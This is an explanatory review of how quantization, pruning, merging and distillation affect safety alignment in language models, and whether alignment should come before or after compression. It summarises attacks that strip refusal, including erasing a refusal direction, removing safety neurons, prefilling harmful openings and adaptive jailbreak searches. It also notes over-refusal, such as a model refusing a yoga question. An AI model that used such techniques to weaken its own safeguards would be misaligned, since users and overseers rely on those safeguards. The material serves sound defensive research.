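# Where alignment should sit in pipelines of quantization, pruning, merging and distillation

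## Background: how a trained model is compressed, merged and tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model writes fluently but will often carry out a harmful request, so developers align it. Alignment, or safety training, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully and follow its developer's rules. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training or reinforcement learning (RL) then raises the probability of answers that people or a scoring program rate highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form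 of preference training, learns from pairs of better and worse answers and penalises the model for moving far from a fixed copy of itself, called the reference model.

The aligned model is often too large or too slow for the phone, laptop or server that has to run it, and four techniques can change it further. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, pruning deletes some weights, merging combines the weights of several models, and distillation trains one model to imitate another. Engineers mostly check that the result is still capable. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that they tend to assume without testing that a 4-bit copy still refuses the same requests.

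### Who performs the late steps

Sometimes the developer quantizes a model before releasing it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, released Kimi K2 Thinking as a native 4-bit model, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page. More often, the developer publishes only 16-bit weights. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that most AI labs leave quantization and format conversion to the community and outside providers.

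Much of that community work appears on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how models drift under compression, drew on seven repositories of GGUF files, the usual format for running a model on a personal computer. The developer Qwen published one, and third-party accounts such as bartowski and mradermacher published the other six. *EvoCache* (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that at least two independent publishers offered 61 of the 100 most popular models. The audit also grouped different publishers' copies of the same model in the same format. In 724 of the 738 groups (98.1%), the copies had no byte-identical files in common. Some of these files may differ only in their metadata, but a safety test of one publisher's copy does not automatically cover another's.

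A model can also go through several of these steps. For example, the repository *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* starts with a model that Moonshot had already released in one 4-bit format and converts most of it to another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models at least two derivations away from the original model.

Companies that run a model on their own servers and sell access to it may compress it as well. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that a quantized variant makes a large model less expensive to serve and gives customers the fast replies they want. *DiFR* (2025) sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far their outputs diverged from those of a 16-bit reference copy. The scores varied substantially between hosts. Moonshot has responded with a checking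 tool for companies that host its models, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists a long-output test that catches quantization damage that doesn't show up in shorter benchmarks.

A "build" is one released file of a model in one numerical format, and the "original" is the uncompressed 16-bit model it was made from. The developer can compress a model before or after alignment, but a volunteer who downloads a finished chat model can only compress it after alignment, unless they are willing to pay for a second round of safety training.

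### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid. For example, on a grid with a step of 0.1, the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.70 become 0.1, −0.3, 0.0 and 0.7. The file then stores only the whole numbers 1, −3, 0 and 7, plus a single copy of the step for the whole group. Each whole number fits in four bits, which can represent sixteen values, such as the integers from −8 to 7.

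Suppose safety training moved one weight from 0.11 to 0.12. Both values round to 0.1, so rounding erases the update. If it moved another weight from 0.14 to 0.16, the rounded weight would jump from 0.1 to 0.2, which is five times the update. Across many weights, an update of 0.01 pushes about one in ten over a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 0.1, ten times the update. The average change is therefore roughly preserved, but a few large jumps replace many small adjustments. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a quantizer designed specifically to preserve the direction of such updates.

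Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model without training it further. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest recipe, which picks the step so that the largest value lands on the largest number the format can hold. In the example, the largest weight is 0.70 and the largest whole number is 7, so the step is 0.1. More elaborate recipes run a small set of texts, the calibration data, through the model to find which weights most need protection from rounding. Quantization-aware training (QAT) continues training the model while rounding its weights in the forward pass, the computation that produces an output, so that the model adapts to the rounding.

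A label on a download page may refer to a file format, a method of choosing the rounded values, or the grid they are rounded to. The bits per weight below include the shared scales. All the figures except NVFP4's are for Kaya's builds. In NVFP4, sixteen weights share an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight.

| Name | Kind | How it works | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | File format | Holds a model for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers; Q4_K_M is a common 4-bit recipe within it | 5.00 (Q4_K_M) |
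| GPTQ | Rounding method | Uses calibration data and an estimate of curvature to limit the change in each layer's output | 4.50 |
| AWQ | Rounding method | Rescales groups of weights so that those with the strongest effect on the activations lose least | 4.50 |
| MXFP4 | Number format | 4-bit floating-point values in blocks of 32 that share a scale | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | Number format | 4-bit floating-point values in blocks of 16, with a finer scale for each block and another for the whole weight matrix | about 4.5 |

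Two builds with the same number of bits can therefore contain different weights. Conversion can also fail outright. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was too badly damaged to include in any analysis, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) is about published quantized files that do not work.

### Pruning, merging and distillation

Pruning removes the parts of a network that score low on some measure of importance. Some methods remove individual weights. For example, removing the two smallest of the four weights above by magnitude would set 0.04 and 0.12 to zero and keep −0.31 and 0.70. Other methods remove neurons, whole layers or experts (the parallel sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of which run for each token). Many importance measures depend on calibration data, and pruning could plausibly harm safety as a result. If the data contains few harmful requests, a part of the network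 that matters mainly for refusal will score low. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier work that found sparse regions of the weights whose removal weakens alignment.

Merging needs no training. It starts from task vectors, each of which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the base model it started from, and adds them back to the base in chosen proportions:

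merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × task vector 1 + λ₂ × task vector 2 + …

Suppose a weight is 0.10 in the base model, 0.14 in a mathematics model and 0.08 in a chat model, so the task vectors are +0.04 and −0.02. With both proportions set to 1, the merged weight is 0.12. With both set to ½, it is 0.11, the average of the two fine-tuned models. If only the chat model has had safety training, averaging keeps half of its safety update, and the mathematics model's task vector may even counteract that half. *LSSF* (2026) treats the change from fine-tuning an aligned model as the wanted task component minus a safety component plus a remainder, so adding a task vector from such a model can make the merged model less safe.

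Models being merged need a common starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that when two trained models are averaged, the loss (training error) of the merged model exceeds their mean loss by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models fine-tuned from the same base stay close together, which keeps this bound small. Popular variants remove some entries from the task vectors before adding them. DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest, while TIES trims small entries and resolves sign conflicts. MergeKit, a free toolkit, lets people with little expertise use these methods.

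Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. In the second case, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens of p(teacher) × log[p(teacher)/p(student)], which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The student is usually smaller, but it can also be a quantized copy of the teacher. Xin and colleagues compared this use of distillation with ordinary QAT on a 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron model. The QAT model matched the original's loss on held-out text, at 0.408, but its output probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.311 from the original's, compared with 0.004 for the distilled model. Held-out loss, the usual measure of damage, can therefore miss changes in a compressed model's behavior.

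### Why refusal might be fragile

Aligned models tend to begin refusals with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two aligned models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers also tested the pretrained versions, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it began its own replies, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began them with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing a few opening tokens, and it seems to do so. On harmful answers, the aligned and pretrained models' probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this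 shallow safety alignment. When they made the aligned models' replies begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A token produces very little learning signal if the model already gives it a high probability. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a pretrained model gives a high probability to the refusal continuing, so the later tokens of a training example produce almost no signal. They prove that if a pretrained model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the probability levels off at around 0.5, so in real models the effect is only a tendency. Training can also counteract it. *Curriculum Learning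 for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of preference training on three models and found that, at tokens 20 to 100, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

A second reason for concern comes from the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing that direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused a question about the health benefits of yoga.

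Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly different: in Gemma-2-9B their typical similarity was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical. But pushing activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. *Minionese* (2026) describes further work in which models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A compression error that shifts activations along one of these refusal directions could still change refusal on many topics at once, either increasing or decreasing it.

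Preference training also moves the weights very little. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each training stage moved the weights of released models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as a fraction of the weights' overall size. Long stretches of pretraining moved them by more than a third, SFT by about 15%, and DPO by between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that preference training and RL left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the four-weight example above, the rounding error is about 6% of the weights' overall size, which is about sixty times as large as a DPO update of 0.1%.

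Size alone does not determine whether a safety update survives rounding. Rounding adds an error on top of the update without necessarily cancelling it, and most changes to the weights hardly affect what a model writes. Shiromani found that released DPO updates changed the output roughly 400 to 23,000 times as much as random changes of the same size. When Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B in high precision and then rounded the result to 16 bits, 48% of the weights returned to their starting values, but the update's measured influence on the output changed by only 3%. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* describes evidence of a "safety basin", a region around an aligned model in which random changes leave refusal intact. If rounding errors behave like random noise, refusal should mostly survive them, but they need not behave that way. Kaya found 4-bit builds of two small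 models that shifted in opposite directions.

### How researchers score refusal

A refusal test gives a model a set of harmful prompts and labels each reply. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Qi and colleagues use that name only for tests that involve an attack and call the rate without an attack the harmfulness rate, but many papers use ASR for both.

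The fastest way to label a reply is to search it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This doesn't show whether the rest of the reply is harmful, or even coherent. Coherence matters for compressed models because a badly damaged one may produce nonsense that neither refuses nor helps. Most researchers therefore use a judge, a second language model that reads the reply and labels it. Arditi and colleagues report both kinds of score.

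Judges make mistakes too. Kaya labelled 800 replies from three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters by hand and found that the judge's labels matched the hand labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. In a test that forced Qwen2.5-3B's replies to start with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies as harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% as harmful. Much of the gap came from replies that hit the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply.

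A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts, so a sound test also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts for this, and the WildJailbreak collection has 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to keep a model from refusing.

All these sets are static tests, which use fixed prompts. An adaptive test searches for prompts that make the particular model comply, and it can find much higher compliance rates. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues list Llama-2-7B as complying with 0.0% of plain requests but 34.5% after an automated search added text tailored to each prompt. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 7.0% and 79.5%.

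Comparing a build with its original requires two numbers. The paired shift is the change in a rate on the same prompts, and churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. If 20 of 400 replies change from refusal to compliance and 20 others change from compliance to refusal, churn is 10% and the shift is zero. In the forced-start test, labels changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts for Kaya's 8-bit builds, very close copies of the originals, with no significant shift in the rate. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that compression has weakened refusal.

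### Orders and the three answers

An arrow shows the order of two steps. In align → quantize, the developer aligns the full-size model and somebody then quantizes it. In distil → align, the developer makes the small model first and then gives it safety training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes distil → align as the prevailing practice for small models and argues for align → distil instead.

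One view is that developers should align the full-size model before compressing it, because it can still produce the rare good answers that preference training needs to reinforce. Another is that they should align the compressed model, so that safety training acts on the weights people will run. A third is that they should align the model before compression but change the compression method to protect what safety training added. A fourth is that the order matters less than testing each released build against its original.

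## The case for aligning the full-size model first

The main argument for aligning first is that preference training needs good answers to reinforce, and compression may already have removed them. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Sungmin Cha and Kyunghyun Cho, September 2025) makes this case in the most detail. The paper is about distillation, but its argument would apply to any compression step that makes rare answers rarer.

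### How the reference model limits training

Reinforcement learning for alignment usually maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

Here the KL divergence is the average of log[p(trained)/p(reference)] over the trained model's own answers, and β sets its weight. If a developer distils first, the reference is the distilled student, and the KL term heavily penalizes the trained model for often giving answers that the student almost never gives.

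Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The good one has probability p under the reference and earns Δ more reward than the bad one. The objective is highest when the trained model's odds of giving the good answer are e^(Δ/β) times the reference's odds, so the good answer reaches a probability of one half only if Δ is at least

β × ln((1 − p)/p)

The table shows this calculation for β = 0.1 and for β = 0.7, the value used in the paper's language-model experiments. The last column is 1/p, the average number of answers the reference must produce to get a good one.

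| Reference probability of the good answer | Reward advantage needed, β = 0.1 | Reward advantage needed, β = 0.7 | Answers per good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.59 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 3.22 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1.38 | 9.67 | 1,000,000 |

The paper describes two ways training can fail. In the "sampling trap", a model that trains on its own answers rarely produces the good one, so it rarely receives the reward. In the "learning trap", the model produces the good answer, but the KL penalty outweighs the reward.

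The paper supports the learning trap by showing that the penalty on the good answer goes to infinity as p goes to zero. This is correct, but the penalty grows very slowly. At β = 0.1, each tenfold drop in p adds only about 0.23 to the advantage needed. The penalty also starts at zero, because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference. Sampling is the more serious problem. Lowering p from one in a hundred to one in a million triples the reward needed but multiplies the number of samples needed by 10,000.

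Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use the same 1/p, averaged over prompts, to measure what they call coverage. They note that when answers are either right or wrong, the most basic training algorithm learns nothing from a batch without a right answer. They also analyse escaping the learning trap by repeatedly replacing the reference with the latest model. In the idealised case, each replacement multiplies the odds by e^(Δ/β) again. At one in a million and β = 0.1, ten rounds would cut the advantage needed from 1.38 to 0.14. Replacing the reference doesn't help the model find its first good answer, though.

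Good coverage doesn't guarantee success either. Huang and colleagues constructed a one-prompt problem in which the starting model needs at most six tries on average to find the best answer. Basic policy-gradient training with a fixed reference still drives that answer's probability close to zero at first, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to bring it back up. A full-size model with high recall is still a better place to start, but the training method matters too.

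### Does the same problem affect DPO?

The paper claims that DPO has a learning trap as well, and here the argument needs correcting. For a pair made up of a better and a worse answer, the size of DPO's gradient depends on σ(−z), where σ is the logistic function and

z = β × (log[p(better)/p(worse)] under the trained model − the same quantity under the reference)

The paper argues that if the reference gives the better answer a tiny probability, z is large and the gradient vanishes. This assumes that the trained model already gives the two answers about equal probability. But at the start of training the trained model equals the reference, so z is 0 and σ(−z) is one half, no matter how rare the better answer is.

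The DPO gradient shrinks only as the trained model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. If the reference model gives the better answer a millionth of the probability of the worse one, then by the time the trained model gives the two answers equal probability, σ(−z) has fallen to 0.20 at β = 0.1, which is 40% of its starting value. At β = 0.7 it has fallen to 0.00006, and at β = 1 to 0.000001. DPO therefore has a learning trap at high β, but the trap is mild at β = 0.1.

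Developers can also avoid relying on the model's own samples by having people or a larger model write the better answers. SFT already does this, and its gradient is largest when the model gives the example answer a low probability.

All of this matters for safety only if the good answers are rare, and plain refusals probably aren't. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B without safety training avoided a harmful answer on 31.4% of harmful instructions, though not always by refusing. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models contain working refusal circuits (sets of components that together produce a refusal) before any safety training, and that a model can have several partly overlapping ones. Recognising a harmful request that is disguised, or written in a language with little training data, may well be rarer, and Cha and Cho's argument fits such cases better.

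### What distillation loses

The claim that distillation drops rare behaviours comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025). The paper measures a student's precision and recall. Precision is the average log-probability that the true distribution gives to the student's samples, and recall is the average log-probability that the student gives to samples from the true distribution. Both are usually negative, and values closer to zero are better.

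Developers often sample from the teacher at a temperature below 1, which raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results. This reduces the probabilities of the rarest answers by the largest factor. In a choice between two answers, a temperature of 0.8 turns a probability of 1% into 0.32%, and one in a million into about one in 32 million.

In a toy example with eight clusters of points, Cha and Cho trained a student that could represent only one cluster. Replacing the true data with an extremely sharpened teacher improved the student's precision from −20.26 to −0.70 but worsened its recall from −2.64 to −42.45.

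The effect was much smaller in language models. The experiment used SmolLM2-1.7B as the true distribution, with a 360-million-parameter teacher trained on its text and 135-million-parameter students trained on the teacher's text. A student trained directly on the 1.7B model's text had a recall of −4.01. With the teacher in between, recall was −4.05 at a temperature of 1, −4.09 at 0.95 and −4.35 at 0.8. Recall here is an average, so it could hide a large loss on a few rare answers, but these results aren't evidence of one. Most of the drop to −4.35 came from lowering the temperature, which the developer chooses.

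### The experiments on order

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* first compares the two orders on simple two-dimensional distributions. The true distribution again has eight clusters. The larger model has six components and the small one has three or four, and the reward is highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. The distil → align pipeline distils the larger model into the small one, then trains the small one on the reward. The align → distil pipeline trains the larger model on the reward before distilling it. The experiments use DPO and two common RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with 20 random seeds for each setting.

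Before alignment, the larger model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-component model. The gap was wider after alignment. Align → distil earned more reward and put more samples near the target in nearly every setting, and longer training didn't bring distil → align up to the same level. Align → distil also varied less between seeds, except when DPO used a fixed set of pairs, where the two orders varied about equally.

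The second experiment used SmolLM2 models. The researchers distilled the 360M model into a 135M one at a temperature of 0.95 and compared the orders over three seeds, with every text starting from the prompt "The". The reward depended on how likely a text was under another 135M model, which they had distilled at a temperature of 0.8. Align → distil did better on reward and closeness to the target with both PPO and DPO, while its recall was higher with PPO and slightly lower with DPO. Under PPO, the aligned 360M model, even before its final distillation, beat the small distil → align model on reward and closeness to the target.

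These results are weak evidence about safety training because the reward was likelihood under another model and no prompt asked for anything harmful. The target also wasn't obviously rare. Distilling at a low temperature produces a model that concentrates on its teacher's most typical text, so the experiment rewarded the models for writing typical text, not for recovering something they had lost. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* replaces "rare yet desirable behaviors" with "specific target capabilities", which is a weaker claim about rarity.

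Recall also varied with model size. Align → distil did its reward training on a 360M model and distil → align on a 135M model, so the larger model may simply have learned the task better. Separating the two explanations would require comparing reference models of the same size but different recall. Cha and Cho call for tests on larger models (around 70 billion parameters), with noisy human preferences and more varied prompts.

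Aligning the model before distilling it also relies on the final distillation to pass the alignment on. This can fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports a case where distillation made safety worse.

### One aligned original, many builds

Aligning first also saves work, whether or not the theory holds. The developer aligns one model, and everyone who makes a build starts from it. If alignment came last, each volunteer who publishes a GGUF file would have to run their own safety training.

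Safety-training each build separately needn't take long. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 steps of safety training on a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters in about 19 minutes. But the run needed about 80 GB of memory, far more than the laptops and phones that people make small builds for have. Each build would also need its own tests for over-refusal and lost capability.

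Aligning a shared full-size model first is most useful when compression is mild. Kaya's 8-bit builds, for example, showed no significant shift in the forced-start test. For harsher compression, the developer can try to make the alignment more robust beforehand.

### Training alignment to survive changes to the weights

Liu and colleagues started from two released chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They gave each 100 more steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples, then ten steps of zeroth-order optimisation, which works without computing gradients directly. Each step measures the loss with a small random change added to the weights and again with it subtracted, then moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. This reduces the average loss around the current weights, not just at one point, so rounding errors should do less damage. The ten steps took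 about two and a half minutes and used a third of the memory of ordinary training.

The table shows the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two rows show the results of applying the ten steps either to the whole model or only to the layers where noise and rounding damaged safety most.

| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
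|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After 100 ordinary steps | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Then ten zeroth-order steps, whole model | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Then ten zeroth-order steps, selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. It cut the rate for 4-bit weights by 12 points and narrowed the gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit models from 10.3 points to 2.3. Zeroth-order steps on the whole model closed the remaining gap, but the rounding of the results suggests that the test used 300 prompts, in which case 2.3 points would be about seven prompts. Still, ten zeroth-order steps lowered the average success rate more than ten further ordinary steps did in every condition the researchers compared.

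One result is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Zeroth-order training prepares a model specifically for random noise in its weights, yet the ten whole-model steps did not change the HarmBench rate when noise was added at two different strengths.

On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, 4-bit weights didn't raise the rate, which was 29.7% for the 16-bit model and 27.7% for the 4-bit one. Ordinary training lowered the 4-bit rate to 8.7%, and zeroth-order steps on the whole model lowered it to 7.7%. The metrics don't include over-refusal, so some of these gains could come from models that refuse more requests of every kind.

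Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried instead to spread refusal over more of the network. They gave each model pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most. They switched off the top 1% and searched again, for five rounds in all, to get a ranked set of safety neurons.

They then turned all of these neurons back on and trained the model with DPO, using 1,000 safety preference pairs and, for some models, 1,000 examples meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They switched off the highest-ranked fifth of the safety neurons at the start of training and the next fifth every 200 steps, so the model had to learn to refuse with the neurons that remained. They restored every neuron at the end of training.

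The table shows scores before and after this training. For the two attacks on the model's internals, a judge rated each reply from 0 to 1 on how useful it was to someone with harmful aims. The jailbreak column shows the average success rate of ten ways of rewording harmful requests.

| Model | Attack that removes safety neurons | Attack that erases the refusal direction | Reworded requests | Over-refusal |
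|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

The attacker in the first column searched for safety neurons afresh in the hardened model, so the gain doesn't come only from moving refusal away from a known list of neurons. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let the attacker remove three times as many neurons, scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. On Gemma, the same DPO training with no neurons switched off lowered the score only from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, and switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38. Most of the benefit therefore came from switching off the right neurons gradually. The over-refusal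 figures may look slightly better than they should, because the training data and the test both used harmless prompts from XSTest, though not the same ones.

These effects are much larger than those of zeroth-order training, but they come from deliberate attacks. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't quantize, merge or distil the hardened models. A model that still refuses after losing the neurons most closely tied to refusal will probably also refuse after pruning for size, which doesn't target those neurons. It's less clear that the benefit would carry over to quantization, which changes nearly every weight slightly.

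Spreading refusal across the network may also make it harder to correct. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning and a form of preference training on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. No method achieved all three of the study's goals: refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and refusal that could still be corrected with small edits. If refusal is spread out and the model turns out to refuse a harmless topic, the developer may have to retrain it, and everyone downstream would then have to rebuild their compressed copies.

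## The case for aligning the model in its compressed form

If a developer aligns a model before compressing it, they train and test the 16-bit version, but most people then run a compressed one. General benchmarks may not reveal how the two differ. If the developer instead does the safety training on the compressed model, people download the same weights that were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the safety tests apply directly to those weights.

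Reinforcement learning strengthens this argument because it rewards and penalises a model's own answers, and compressed models make some mistakes that uncompressed models don't. In *QaRL* (2026), Gu, Wang and colleagues found that low-bit models tend to lapse into repetitive, garbled text in long answers, especially early in training. Reinforcement learning can't teach a 16-bit model to avoid such text if the model never writes it.

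### How training works when the weights are rounded

QAT keeps a precise copy of every weight, called the latent weight, and rounds it each time the model computes an output. On the earlier grid with a step of 0.1, a latent weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.1. Suppose a larger value would make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request, and each training step adds 0.005. The first five steps don't change the output. By the seventh, the latent weight is 0.155 and the model computes with 0.2. If that change also makes the model refuse harmless requests, and the training data includes some, the loss rises and later steps can push the weight back or adjust others to compensate.

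If the model had been aligned before it was quantized, training might have stopped at 0.14, where the 16-bit model already refused well enough, and rounding would then have undone the change.

Rounding is a staircase function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would never move the latent weights. QAT instead uses the straight-through estimator (STE), which computes approximate gradients by treating the rounded weight as equal to the latent one. At the end of training, the developer rounds the latent weights once more and releases the rounded values, which are the ones the model was already using.

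This works only if the rounding in training matches the rounding in the program that runs the model. In *QATFactory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) present a free training toolkit that copies the rounding rules of three widely used programs, including llama.cpp. They note that other toolkits may use a different grid or scaling rules, and that a model can train successfully and then fail to load.

Training with exactly the rounding used in deployment isn't always best. NVFP4 deployment rounds both weights and activations, but Xu and colleagues generally got better NVFP4 models by rounding only the weights during training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 47.7% on their benchmarks when trained that way and 46.6% when training rounded both. Qwen3.5-9B averaged the same either way. MXFP4 models did better with both rounded. A developer who trains a model in compressed form may therefore still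 be training something slightly different from what ships, and has to test the exported file.

### Models that developers aligned this way

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models post-trained with their expert weights in MXFP4. The experts hold about 98% of the larger model's 117 billion parameters. The larger model's file takes up 60.8 GiB, instead of roughly 218 GiB at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on a single 80 GB processor.

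OpenAI also used post-training to teach these models to refuse. It used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and trained the models to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI then ran its evaluations in the same MXFP4 format. It didn't release a 16-bit original, so outsiders can't measure how much aligning the models in compressed form helped.

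Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking. It used quantization-aware training during post-training, rounding the expert weights to 4-bit integers, and measured all its published benchmark scores at that precision.

Meta's quantized Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, went through more steps. Before alignment, Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B and restored some of the lost ability by distillation from the 8B and 70B models. It began alignment with SFT, then ran another round of SFT with QAT. It then froze the rounded weights and trained LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Finally, it ran DPO on the whole model, adapters included, so quantization came in the middle of alignment.

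The adapters may matter for safety because they stay in 16 bits. Shiromani measured the changes DPO makes and found them very small, and an adapter can store them without rounding.

### Quantization-aware distillation and reinforcement learning

Ordinary QAT trains the rounded model with the same kind of loss used to train the original. This is simple after SFT, but RL doesn't provide a fixed set of example answers to reuse. Developers can reuse the SFT data from before the RL stage, but this may undo what the model learned through RL.

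Xin and colleagues tested this on AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B, a model trained with RL for mathematics and code. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) used the same SFT data but trained the rounded model to match the original's output probabilities. The table gives percentage accuracy on two years of a mathematics competition and on a coding benchmark.

| Test | 16-bit original | NVFP4, PTQ | NVFP4, QAT | NVFP4, QAD |
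|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |

QAT did much more damage than rounding alone. It trained the model to imitate answers that predated RL, whereas QAD trained it to match the RL-trained original's outputs on the same texts. Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern. It scored 73.0% on graduate-level science questions in 16 bits, 66.0% after QAT and 72.7% after QAD. If a developer taught refusal by RL, QAT on older data could plausibly weaken it in the same way.

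QAD also seems to carry over abilities that its data doesn't cover. AceReason still scored 62.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, after QAD on code alone. This is mildly encouraging for safety, since a typical training mix contains few harmful requests, but mathematics and code have more in common with each other than either has with refusal.

QAD is a repair step for an already aligned model. It copies the original's alignment, including any faults. Quantization-aware reinforcement learning (QARL), by contrast, lets the compressed model learn new behaviour. In Xu and colleagues' version, a low-bit copy of the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program scores them. The training server simulates the rounding while updating the latent weights, then rounds the new weights and sends them to the low-bit copy.

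They trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way in NVFP4 for 1,024 steps on mathematics problems. The resulting model scored 2.7 points higher, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, than a model trained with 16-bit RL and then quantized with PTQ. Training was also 1.23 times as fast, because low-bit models generate text faster.

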